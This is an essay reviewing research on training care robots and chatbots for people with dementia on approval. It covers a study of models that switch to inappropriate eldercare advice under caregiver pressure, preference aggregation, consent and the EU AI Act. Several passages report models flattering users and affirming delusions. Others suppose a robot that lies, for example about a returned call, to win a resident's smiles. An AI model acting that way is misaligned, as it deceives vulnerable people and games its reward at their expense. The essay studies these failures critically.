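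In some conversations, the simulated caregiver asked for advice neutrally. In others, she said she wanted the worse option and pressed for it for up to five turns. Another model judged whether the advice was still appropriate. The researchers counted how often an adviser that had answered the neutral question well then gave inappropriate advice.

Across the three kinds of case, a preference for the worse option increased these switches by 10 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. The eldercare results below include one model, Muse Spark 1.3, that the researchers didn't test on animals.

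| Model | Switched after neutral questions | Switched when the caregiver wanted the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 4.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.1% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.7% | 35.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.9% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.7% | 67.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.2% | 77.0% |

Newer models exist, including GPT-6 Luna, which did the judging. The models in the table also differ so much that a new one may not behave like the average.

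Across all three kinds of case, Claude Sonnet 5 had switched in 7% of conversations at its first answer, 42% after one more message and 70% by the fifth turn, so a test with a single question would have missed most of the switches. For every model, the most effective form of pressure was to say that nothing else was manageable. Real caregivers often have good reason to say this, and a good adviser would look for a workable plan that was still safe.

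Mishra and colleagues also tested models on 112 eldercare cases in which the older person could plausibly have asked for herself, with either the patient or her adult child as the user. Among the six models tested on all three kinds of case, a preference for the worse option raised switching by 35.4 points when the patient expressed it and 33.4 points when the caregiver did. This difference could easily be due to chance.

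The best treatment for an infection doesn't depend on who asks about it, so one could defend this result. But a patient who turns down the best treatment is making a choice about her own body, and her daughter's preference doesn't have the same authority. When a caregiver pressed for the worse option, the models also seldom asked about the patient's wishes or suggested checking them. They did so in 12.6% of the replies where the advice first went wrong and 17.5% of the final replies where it stayed appropriate.

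The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations, half neutral and half with a preference for the worse option. One trainee agreed with the automatic judge about whether and when the advice first went wrong in 80% of conversations, and the other in 73%. They agreed with each other in 78%. The preference raised switching by 47 points according to the judge, but by only 20 and 17 points according to the trainees. With so few conversations, even those smaller increases could be due to chance.

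The gap arose in the neutral conversations. The researchers had picked only those that the judge had passed, so its failure rate there was necessarily zero, while each trainee found faults in eight of the 30. When the caregiver wanted the worse option, all three found nearly the same number of failures. The models may therefore give bad advice about as often as the judge reported, but less often because of the caregiver's preference.

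Telling the adviser whom it should serve helped a little. The researchers added an instruction saying that the patient was the main beneficiary and that a warning didn't make an inappropriate action acceptable. They tested it only on the children's cases and three models. When the caregiver wanted the worse option and pressed for it in a particular style, such as pleading fear or lack of time, switching fell from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 80.8% to 77.2% for Qwen 3 8B. Developers should include such an instruction because it takes almost no effort, but it doesn't prevent most of the switching.

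CareDistance tested finished models, so it can't show that approval training caused the failures. Its results are still relevant to the star ratings that the care assistant enters for Ruth. If the assistant prefers a quiet afternoon and the robot learns from those ratings, the behavior of current models gives little reason to expect the robot to ask what Ruth prefers.

### From chatbots to people with dementia

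No published experiment appears to have trained a system on approval from people with dementia, so the case for worrying about Ruth depends on how closely her situation resembles those researchers have studied.

The booking setting is probably the closest match to care. Suppose Ruth asks the robot to ring her daughter and the call fails. If the robot says that her daughter will ring back soon, Ruth settles down and smiles. A traveller with a false booking finds out at the airport and can complain, but Ruth may have forgotten by supper that she asked. The lie then earns approval that no later disapproval cancels. This can happen even if Ruth isn't gullible, as long as she can't see or remember what the robot did.

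A robot that has spent a year with Ruth could also learn which tricks for winning approval work on her in particular. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot trained on paid annotators usually has no information about the individual who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on the average annotator.

But the simulated users were caricatures written to be easily convinced, and many people with dementia are not like that. Ruth, for example, pushes the robot away when it annoys her. A robot that learned only from her would also get just 140 or so reactions a week, so it would discover a manipulative tactic slowly, if at all, whereas the researchers could generate as many conversations as they needed. A company that pooled feedback from thousands of customers would lose this protection. If only one customer in fifty had moderate dementia, its situation would also resemble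 the experiment with 2% gameable users, and average satisfaction scores would barely reflect any harm to that group.

The danger depends most on what the robot can do. If it uses Ruth's smiles only to learn which approved songs to play, the worst it can do is play the wrong song. It has many more ways to win a smile without helping her if it can also talk freely, make promises and decide when to call a nurse. The evidence justifies not training those abilities on approval until someone has tested this safely, but it doesn't show how often a robot trained on approval would mislead a resident.

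### When approval is the benefit

Defenders of approval training can reply that pleasing someone is sometimes the goal. Suppose Ruth wakes at three in the morning and doesn't know where she is. A robot speaks to her softly and plays a song she has known since childhood, and her face relaxes. She needed to feel safe, and her relaxed face is good evidence that she does.

Some evidence supports the reply. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, cite research in which people felt briefly less lonely after using an AI companion over the course of a week. They add that repeated use isn't harmful in itself, and that anyone who claims it is must name a bad outcome and show that the system contributes to it. That demand is fair, and it applies equally to critics of chatbots and of Ruth's robot.

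The reply holds when Ruth needs comfort and her own reaction, rather than a staff rating, shows fairly directly whether she feels it. It fails when her distress is a sign of another problem. If she woke because her hip hurts, the song may calm her for ten minutes and delay the painkillers until morning. A robot rewarded for a relaxed face would have no reason to call the nurse, especially if a nurse turning on the light tends to upset her.

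A system can also comfort someone without agreeing with them. Suppose Ruth is sure that someone has stolen her purse. *Position*, the paper that proposes training language models for users' long-term well-being, warns that emotional support can turn into endorsing the person's beliefs when ratings reward affirmation. It cites reports of chatbots that kept confirming frightened users' delusions. The robot could say that losing a purse is upsetting and call someone to help her look for it. If it agreed that someone had stolen it, she might feel even better understood, but she might also be afraid of the care assistant the next morning.

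## Ways to collect and combine preference evidence in care

A robot has to respond within seconds when Ruth says that someone has stolen her purse, but most questions about what she wants can wait a week. During that week, staff can ask her on several days, when she is at her best, and watch what she does afterwards. Researchers have tried most of these steps with people who have dementia, but they have rarely combined them all and have hardly ever used them to train a system.

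### A week of asking

Suppose the staff want to know whether Ruth would rather spend her afternoons in the home's singing group or listening to records in her room. At eleven in the morning, when she is usually at her clearest, a care assistant sits with her for ten minutes and shows her a photograph of each activity, tossing a coin to decide which to show first. Ruth can point to one, say what she thinks or pick a third card that means "neither". If she turns away or gets upset, the assistant puts the photographs away and records a refusal. If she chooses an activity, she does it that afternoon, and the staff note whether she stays.

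The assistant then asks again on other days, though each extra day adds less. If Ruth's choices are right 70% of the time and her mistakes are independent, her majority choice is right about 84% of the time after five days and 87% after seven. The staff might learn more by watching whether she stays in the singing group.

| Step | What people have tried | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Short sessions at the person's best time | Researchers keep sessions short, and some advise avoiding late afternoons | Working out each person's best time from her own answers |
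| Few concrete options in random order | Assessors offer people with dementia real objects or pictures | A robot that offers choices this way by itself |
| Repetition across days | Researchers have repeated interviews and object choices after days, weeks and months | Setting the number of repeats by how much the decision matters |
| Dissent that always stops the action | Some research protocols treat resistance as withdrawal, one of them only after three treatment days | A robot that stops at the first refusal every time |
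| Early recording of wishes | People write advance directives about treatment | Records that guide a companion robot years later |
| Independent raters | Trained coders have scored videos of robot sessions | Routine checks by people with no ties to the vendor or the home |
| Outcomes tracked apart from approval | Robot trials measure agitation and activity | Switching off a robot's learning when these get worse |

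Ruth can no longer record her wishes, so people need to do this early. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025), 16 healthy older adults and nine people in early cognitive decline, each with a family caregiver, discussed storyboards of AI assistants. The healthy participants wanted an assistant that would already know them well if they ever declined, but they were reluctant to start using one because they worried it would make dementia more likely. Some of those already in decline thought an assistant that knew them well could speak up for them later. The participants saw only storyboards, so the study can't show whether an assistant would represent them accurately.

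People could also record their wishes without living with an assistant for years. Soon after her diagnosis, Ruth could have made an hour-long film explaining what she would hate even if she later seemed to enjoy it, which of her tastes she would be happy to see change, and whose judgement she would trust if her daughter and the staff disagreed. She could then have watched it with someone every few months, while she could still follow it, and corrected anything she no longer agreed with.

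The people who rate the robot should have nothing to gain from its success. For example, a rater from a local university could watch short clips of Ruth's sessions in random order, without knowing whether the robot was learning from her or following a fixed playlist. A second rater could score some of the same clips to check that they agreed. Nurses would track her welfare separately. The home should also decide in advance when to switch off the learning, such as after a month in which Ruth smiles at the robot more often but eats fewer meals with other residents.

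### Caregivers choose the photographs

Developers of care robots also have to decide who can overrule whom. *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes Speaking Memories, a system that lets a humanoid robot talk with people about their own photographs. Before a session, the person or a caregiver uploads photographs and notes about the person's life, routines and emotional triggers. The person then picks a photograph on the robot's tablet and presses a button to speak. A language model writes the robot's replies using the notes, the person's words and snapshots of their face. The person can ask to move on to another photograph at any time.

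In practice, the caregiver largely controls what is offered and the person chooses from it. Zhao and colleagues give no rule for resolving disagreements between the two, for instance if Ruth's daughter uploads a wedding photograph that Ruth wants removed. Caregivers asked for more control through the website, and the researchers suggest letting them adjust the robot's pace, emotional tone and choice of prompts. This could help a resident who needs longer pauses, but caregivers would also make more decisions on her behalf.

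The team tried the system at two senior centres and then with people in assisted living and memory care. The results cover one healthy older adult and 11 people with mild dementia, who each had one session of 5 to 30 minutes with a researcher and a caregiver nearby. Every participant needed a caregiver willing to take part, and the team excluded people with severe communication difficulties. Ruth's and Walter's dementia would have been too advanced for the study.

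Participants rated the robot's attractiveness at 4.7 out of 5, but two sessions show why a separate measure is useful. One woman showed signs of resistance and agitation before her session, which went ahead anyway and lasted five minutes. Software recorded her looking at the robot or its tablet the whole time, yet nothing she said was about the photograph. Another woman lost interest after three exchanges, although the software classed 89% of her facial expressions as positive, the highest share in the study. A robot that learned from gaze or smiles could have counted both sessions as successes. If dissent always stopped the action, the first woman's session would not have started that day.

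### Medication prompts that give only as much help as needed

Occupational therapists try to give people the least help that lets them finish a task. In *Assist-As-Needed*, Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025) built a robot that applies this principle to taking medicine. It starts with a spoken reminder, then adds gestures, and finally leads the person to the bottle and talks them through each step.

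The person starts the guidance by pressing a button, which gives her some control. But the language model is instructed to keep her engaged and motivated to finish the task if she is reluctant. Gangaraju and colleagues describe no point at which a refusal ends the routine or a caregiver takes over. Ruth may have a good reason for refusing a tablet, such as finding it hard to swallow, so the robot should stop and tell a nurse.

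Twelve healthy adults, nine of them between 20 and 30 years old, tested the robot in a university laboratory. They found an empty pill bottle in about 30 seconds when the robot led them to it, compared with 92 seconds when they searched by themselves and could ask for spoken hints. The guided search always came second, so practice may have helped, although the researchers moved the bottle between searches. The test compared two fixed kinds of help, so it can't show whether the robot chooses the right level for each person. The recording buttons also confused participants, which is a serious problem if someone with dementia has to press them to get help.

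### Adding up reasons when people disagree

In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) propose a method for cases where a caregiver and the person receiving care want different things. In their example, a robot tests an older person's balance and walking, something goes wrong, and the person and caregiver disagree about whether to repeat the test. Each gives reasons, and the robot adds its own observations, such as a risk of falling.

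Each reason starts with a score between 0 and 1, usually 0.5, which other reasons can raise or lower. For each option, the robot adds up the scores of the reasons that directly support it and subtracts those that directly oppose it. If the result, E, is positive, the option's strength is

strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × E² / (1 + E²)

If E is negative, the robot subtracts the second term instead of adding it. It then chooses the stronger option.

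Suppose the caregiver gives two reasons for repeating the test and the person says only that she is short of time. E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so repeating has a strength of 0.6 and not repeating has 0.4. Then she loses her balance. The robot adds the risk of falling as a reason against repeating, with a value of 0.6 because the lost balance supports it. E falls to −0.1, and not repeating becomes the stronger option, at 0.505 to 0.495. The robot can respond to new information without retraining, and anyone can check which reasons changed the decision.

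However, the person has no veto. If the caregiver gives three reasons for repeating the test and the person says only that she doesn't feel safe, repeating wins by 0.75 to 0.25 unless the robot adds an observation against it. A plain "no" has no weight unless someone enters it as a reason. This puts people with dementia at a disadvantage, since many can refuse something more easily than they can explain why.

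Civit and colleagues calculated the outcome for every combination of the reasons on their list. When the person opposed repeating the test, the robot overruled her in 13.4% of combinations. That rose to 39.2% when the researchers left out the risk of falling, so her refusal often prevailed because the robot had detected a danger. When she wanted to repeat the test and the caregiver didn't, she got her way in 1.6% of combinations. These percentages don't predict how often each outcome would occur, because some combinations are much more likely than others.

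Health professionals and people receiving care helped choose the reasons, but Civit and colleagues haven't tested the method in a user trial. They warn that giving more weight to a caregiver's expertise could put the caregiver's preferences ahead of the person's autonomy. A developer could reduce this problem by letting a refusal remove an option before the robot adds up the scores. The robot could then use the scores to choose between the remaining options, such as trying again tomorrow or asking a physiotherapist to do the test.

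### Combining two uncertain answers

Ruth chooses the singing group (A), but her daughter says Ruth would rather listen to records (B). Suppose Ruth's choices are right 70% of the time and her daughter's predictions are right 68% of the time. The 68% figure comes from research on how well surrogates predict treatment choices, so it only illustrates the method here.

Ruth is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33, times as likely to choose A if she prefers it as she is if she prefers B. Her daughter is 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47, times as likely to say B if Ruth prefers A as she is if Ruth prefers B. If A and B seemed equally likely beforehand, then

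odds of A = (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.32 / 0.68) ≈ 1.10

probability of A = 1.10 / (1 + 1.10) ≈ 52%

The two answers almost cancel out, so the system should ask again. In the meantime, it should prefer a step that is easy to reverse. For example, an assistant could take Ruth to the singing group for one afternoon and bring her back as soon as she wants to leave. If Ruth chooses A on two more days, and those choices are independent, the odds of A rise to 1.10 × 2.33 × 2.33, or about 6 to 1, which is a probability of about 86%.

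That is plenty for choosing an afternoon activity, but it may not be enough for an irreversible decision. Suppose Ruth's family is trying to work out whether she would like to give away her piano. If giving it away against her wishes would be nine times as bad as keeping it against her wishes, they should be more than 90% sure she wants to give it away before they do so.

The result also depends on how accurate the answers are, which nobody knows exactly. If Ruth's choices were right only 60% of the time, the same three choices and her daughter's answer would give A a probability of about 61%.

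Shared bias causes a different problem, because the calculation treats every answer as new evidence. For example, the care assistant may sound more cheerful whenever she mentions singing. If there is a 50% chance that this made Ruth's second and third choices copies of her first, the probability of A is about 60% instead of 86%. If they were certainly copies, it would be 52%. Ruth and her daughter can share a bias too. If both had said A independently, its probability would be about 83%, but if her daughter was only repeating what Ruth had told her that morning, it would be 70%, because the daughter's answer would add no evidence.

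Staff can reduce this risk by having different people ask Ruth on different days and by asking her daughter separately. They should also ask the daughter for the reason behind her answer, because "she has always hated groups" is different evidence from "she told me so this morning". A robot that stores only the letter B loses this distinction.

The calculation also assumes that everyone is estimating the same preference. Ruth's choice may be evidence of what she wants now, while her daughter may be describing what Ruth would have wanted before she became ill. If both are right, a 52% probability of A doesn't estimate either preference, and more data would only hide the disagreement. The system should keep two estimates and show both to whoever has to decide. Multiplying the odds can't settle which estimate has authority over this decision, so the staff and family have to.

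### Consent that lapses

Ruth may have agreed to the robot when she could still understand what it recorded. Two years later, the company may hold hundreds of hours of her speech and could use them to chart her decline. Her signature is still formally valid, but she may no longer understand the arrangement.

One proposal is to make Ruth's consent expire, perhaps every three months, or sooner if the company finds a new use for the recordings or staff notice a marked change in her understanding. Someone independent would then explain the system again and ask her to say in her own words what it records and who can see it. If she still had capacity for the decision, she would choose again; otherwise, the person with legal authority would have to decide, taking account of her past and present wishes.

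The robot could stay when Ruth's consent lapses. By default, it would stop storing recordings and learning from her but would still play songs when she asked, so that she wouldn't lose something she enjoys because a consent form had expired. She could also say in advance what should happen. For example, she could let the robot go on learning which songs she likes but require the company to delete recordings of her voice. Her refusal on the day would still stop the session, whatever she or anyone else had signed.

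In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten older people with cognitive decline and their informal caregivers three times over about three weeks, and explained the study again before each interview. They weren't testing expiring consent, and all the participants could consent for themselves, so the researchers didn't have to decide what to do when someone no longer could. Keeping track of consent is also difficult. Zhao and colleagues had to exclude five healthy older adults from their results because signed consent forms were missing.

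The explanation also has to be accurate. Zhao and colleagues say that raw recordings stay on local equipment and never go to outside companies. Yet they also describe sending up to three images of the person's face and a transcript of her words to a commercial cloud language model each time she speaks. Ruth or her representative would need to know this before agreeing.

### Secrets within the family

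The older people Lee and colleagues interviewed often wanted to limit what others knew about their care, whereas many systems for coordinating care give relatives a shared view of everything that happens. One 86-year-old woman needed help getting dressed every morning and left her front door unlocked so that her neighbour could come in. She hid this from her son because she wanted to stay independent of him. Others told a neighbour who drove them to an appointment when and where it was, but not what it was for.

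If Ruth's robot sent her daughter a daily summary, the summary could reveal things Ruth had told the robot because her daughter wasn't there. While she has capacity, Ruth should be able to choose what each person sees. Her daughter might get a message when the robot breaks down but no transcripts, while a nurse sees reports of pain. These choices should stay in force when Ruth loses the capacity to change them. A surrogate may need some private information to make a particular decision, but doesn't need access to every conversation for that.

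Secrecy can be dangerous, as in the case of the unlocked door. But someone could make the woman safer by fitting a key safe, without telling her son how much help she gets. A system that detects a serious risk should first tell Ruth and suggest ways to deal with it. If she can't understand the risk or act on it, the system should tell the person best placed to help only what they need to know.

Relatives also need privacy. Ruth's daughter might write in her mother's profile that she finds visiting exhausting, and a language model with access to the note could mention it in conversation. The system should keep a caregiver's private notes separate from what the robot may talk about.

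### When exploiting a vulnerability is illegal

In the European Union, some of these failures could be illegal as well as bad care. According to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*, the AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The rehabilitation network EPR notes that the official guidance explicitly includes cognitive limitations.

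Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* stresses that the ban applies only if a system meets all of its conditions. Someone must sell the system, put it into service or use it, so a care home could be responsible as well as the vendor. The system must exploit one of the listed vulnerabilities, with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The distortion must cause significant harm to that person or someone else, or be reasonably likely to. Nobody has to intend any of this, which matters because a robot trained on smiles could learn to exploit Ruth's poor memory without anyone having planned it.

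The distortion must also go beyond what Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* calls "lawful persuasion". Encouraging Ruth to try the singing group would normally be allowed, but telling her every evening that her friends had asked her to stay away would be much harder to defend.

The Act doesn't define significant harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, explain the term under Article 5(1)(a). That article bans manipulation and has the same harm condition. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Authorities should consider how severe it is, how it builds up over time, how many people it affects, and whether it is lasting or reversible. Short-lived, reversible effects may count for less unless they happen often. Older and disabled people may be more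 susceptible, so harm that is less significant for most people may be significant for them.

By this standard, a few pop songs in a childish voice would almost certainly not break the law, even if they offend Ruth's daughter. A robot that drew Ruth away from other residents for months would be more serious, particularly if she became depressed or stopped eating. One that used her fear of being alone to sell her a costly subscription she didn't understand could cause significant financial harm. Holla's *The AI Act explained* gives the similar example of a system that offers older people more expensive insurance because of their reduced cognitive abilities.

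The European Commission also considers a well-being chatbot designed to encourage healthy habits. If it exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads some to exercise dangerously, it can still fall under Article 5(1)(a), provided the harm was reasonably likely and the provider hadn't taken suitable steps to prevent it. A company selling Ruth's robot would therefore be unwise to rely on good intentions or high satisfaction scores. It would have a better defence if it had tested the robot with people who have moderate dementia, tracked harm separately from approval, and switched off the learning when the two began to diverge.
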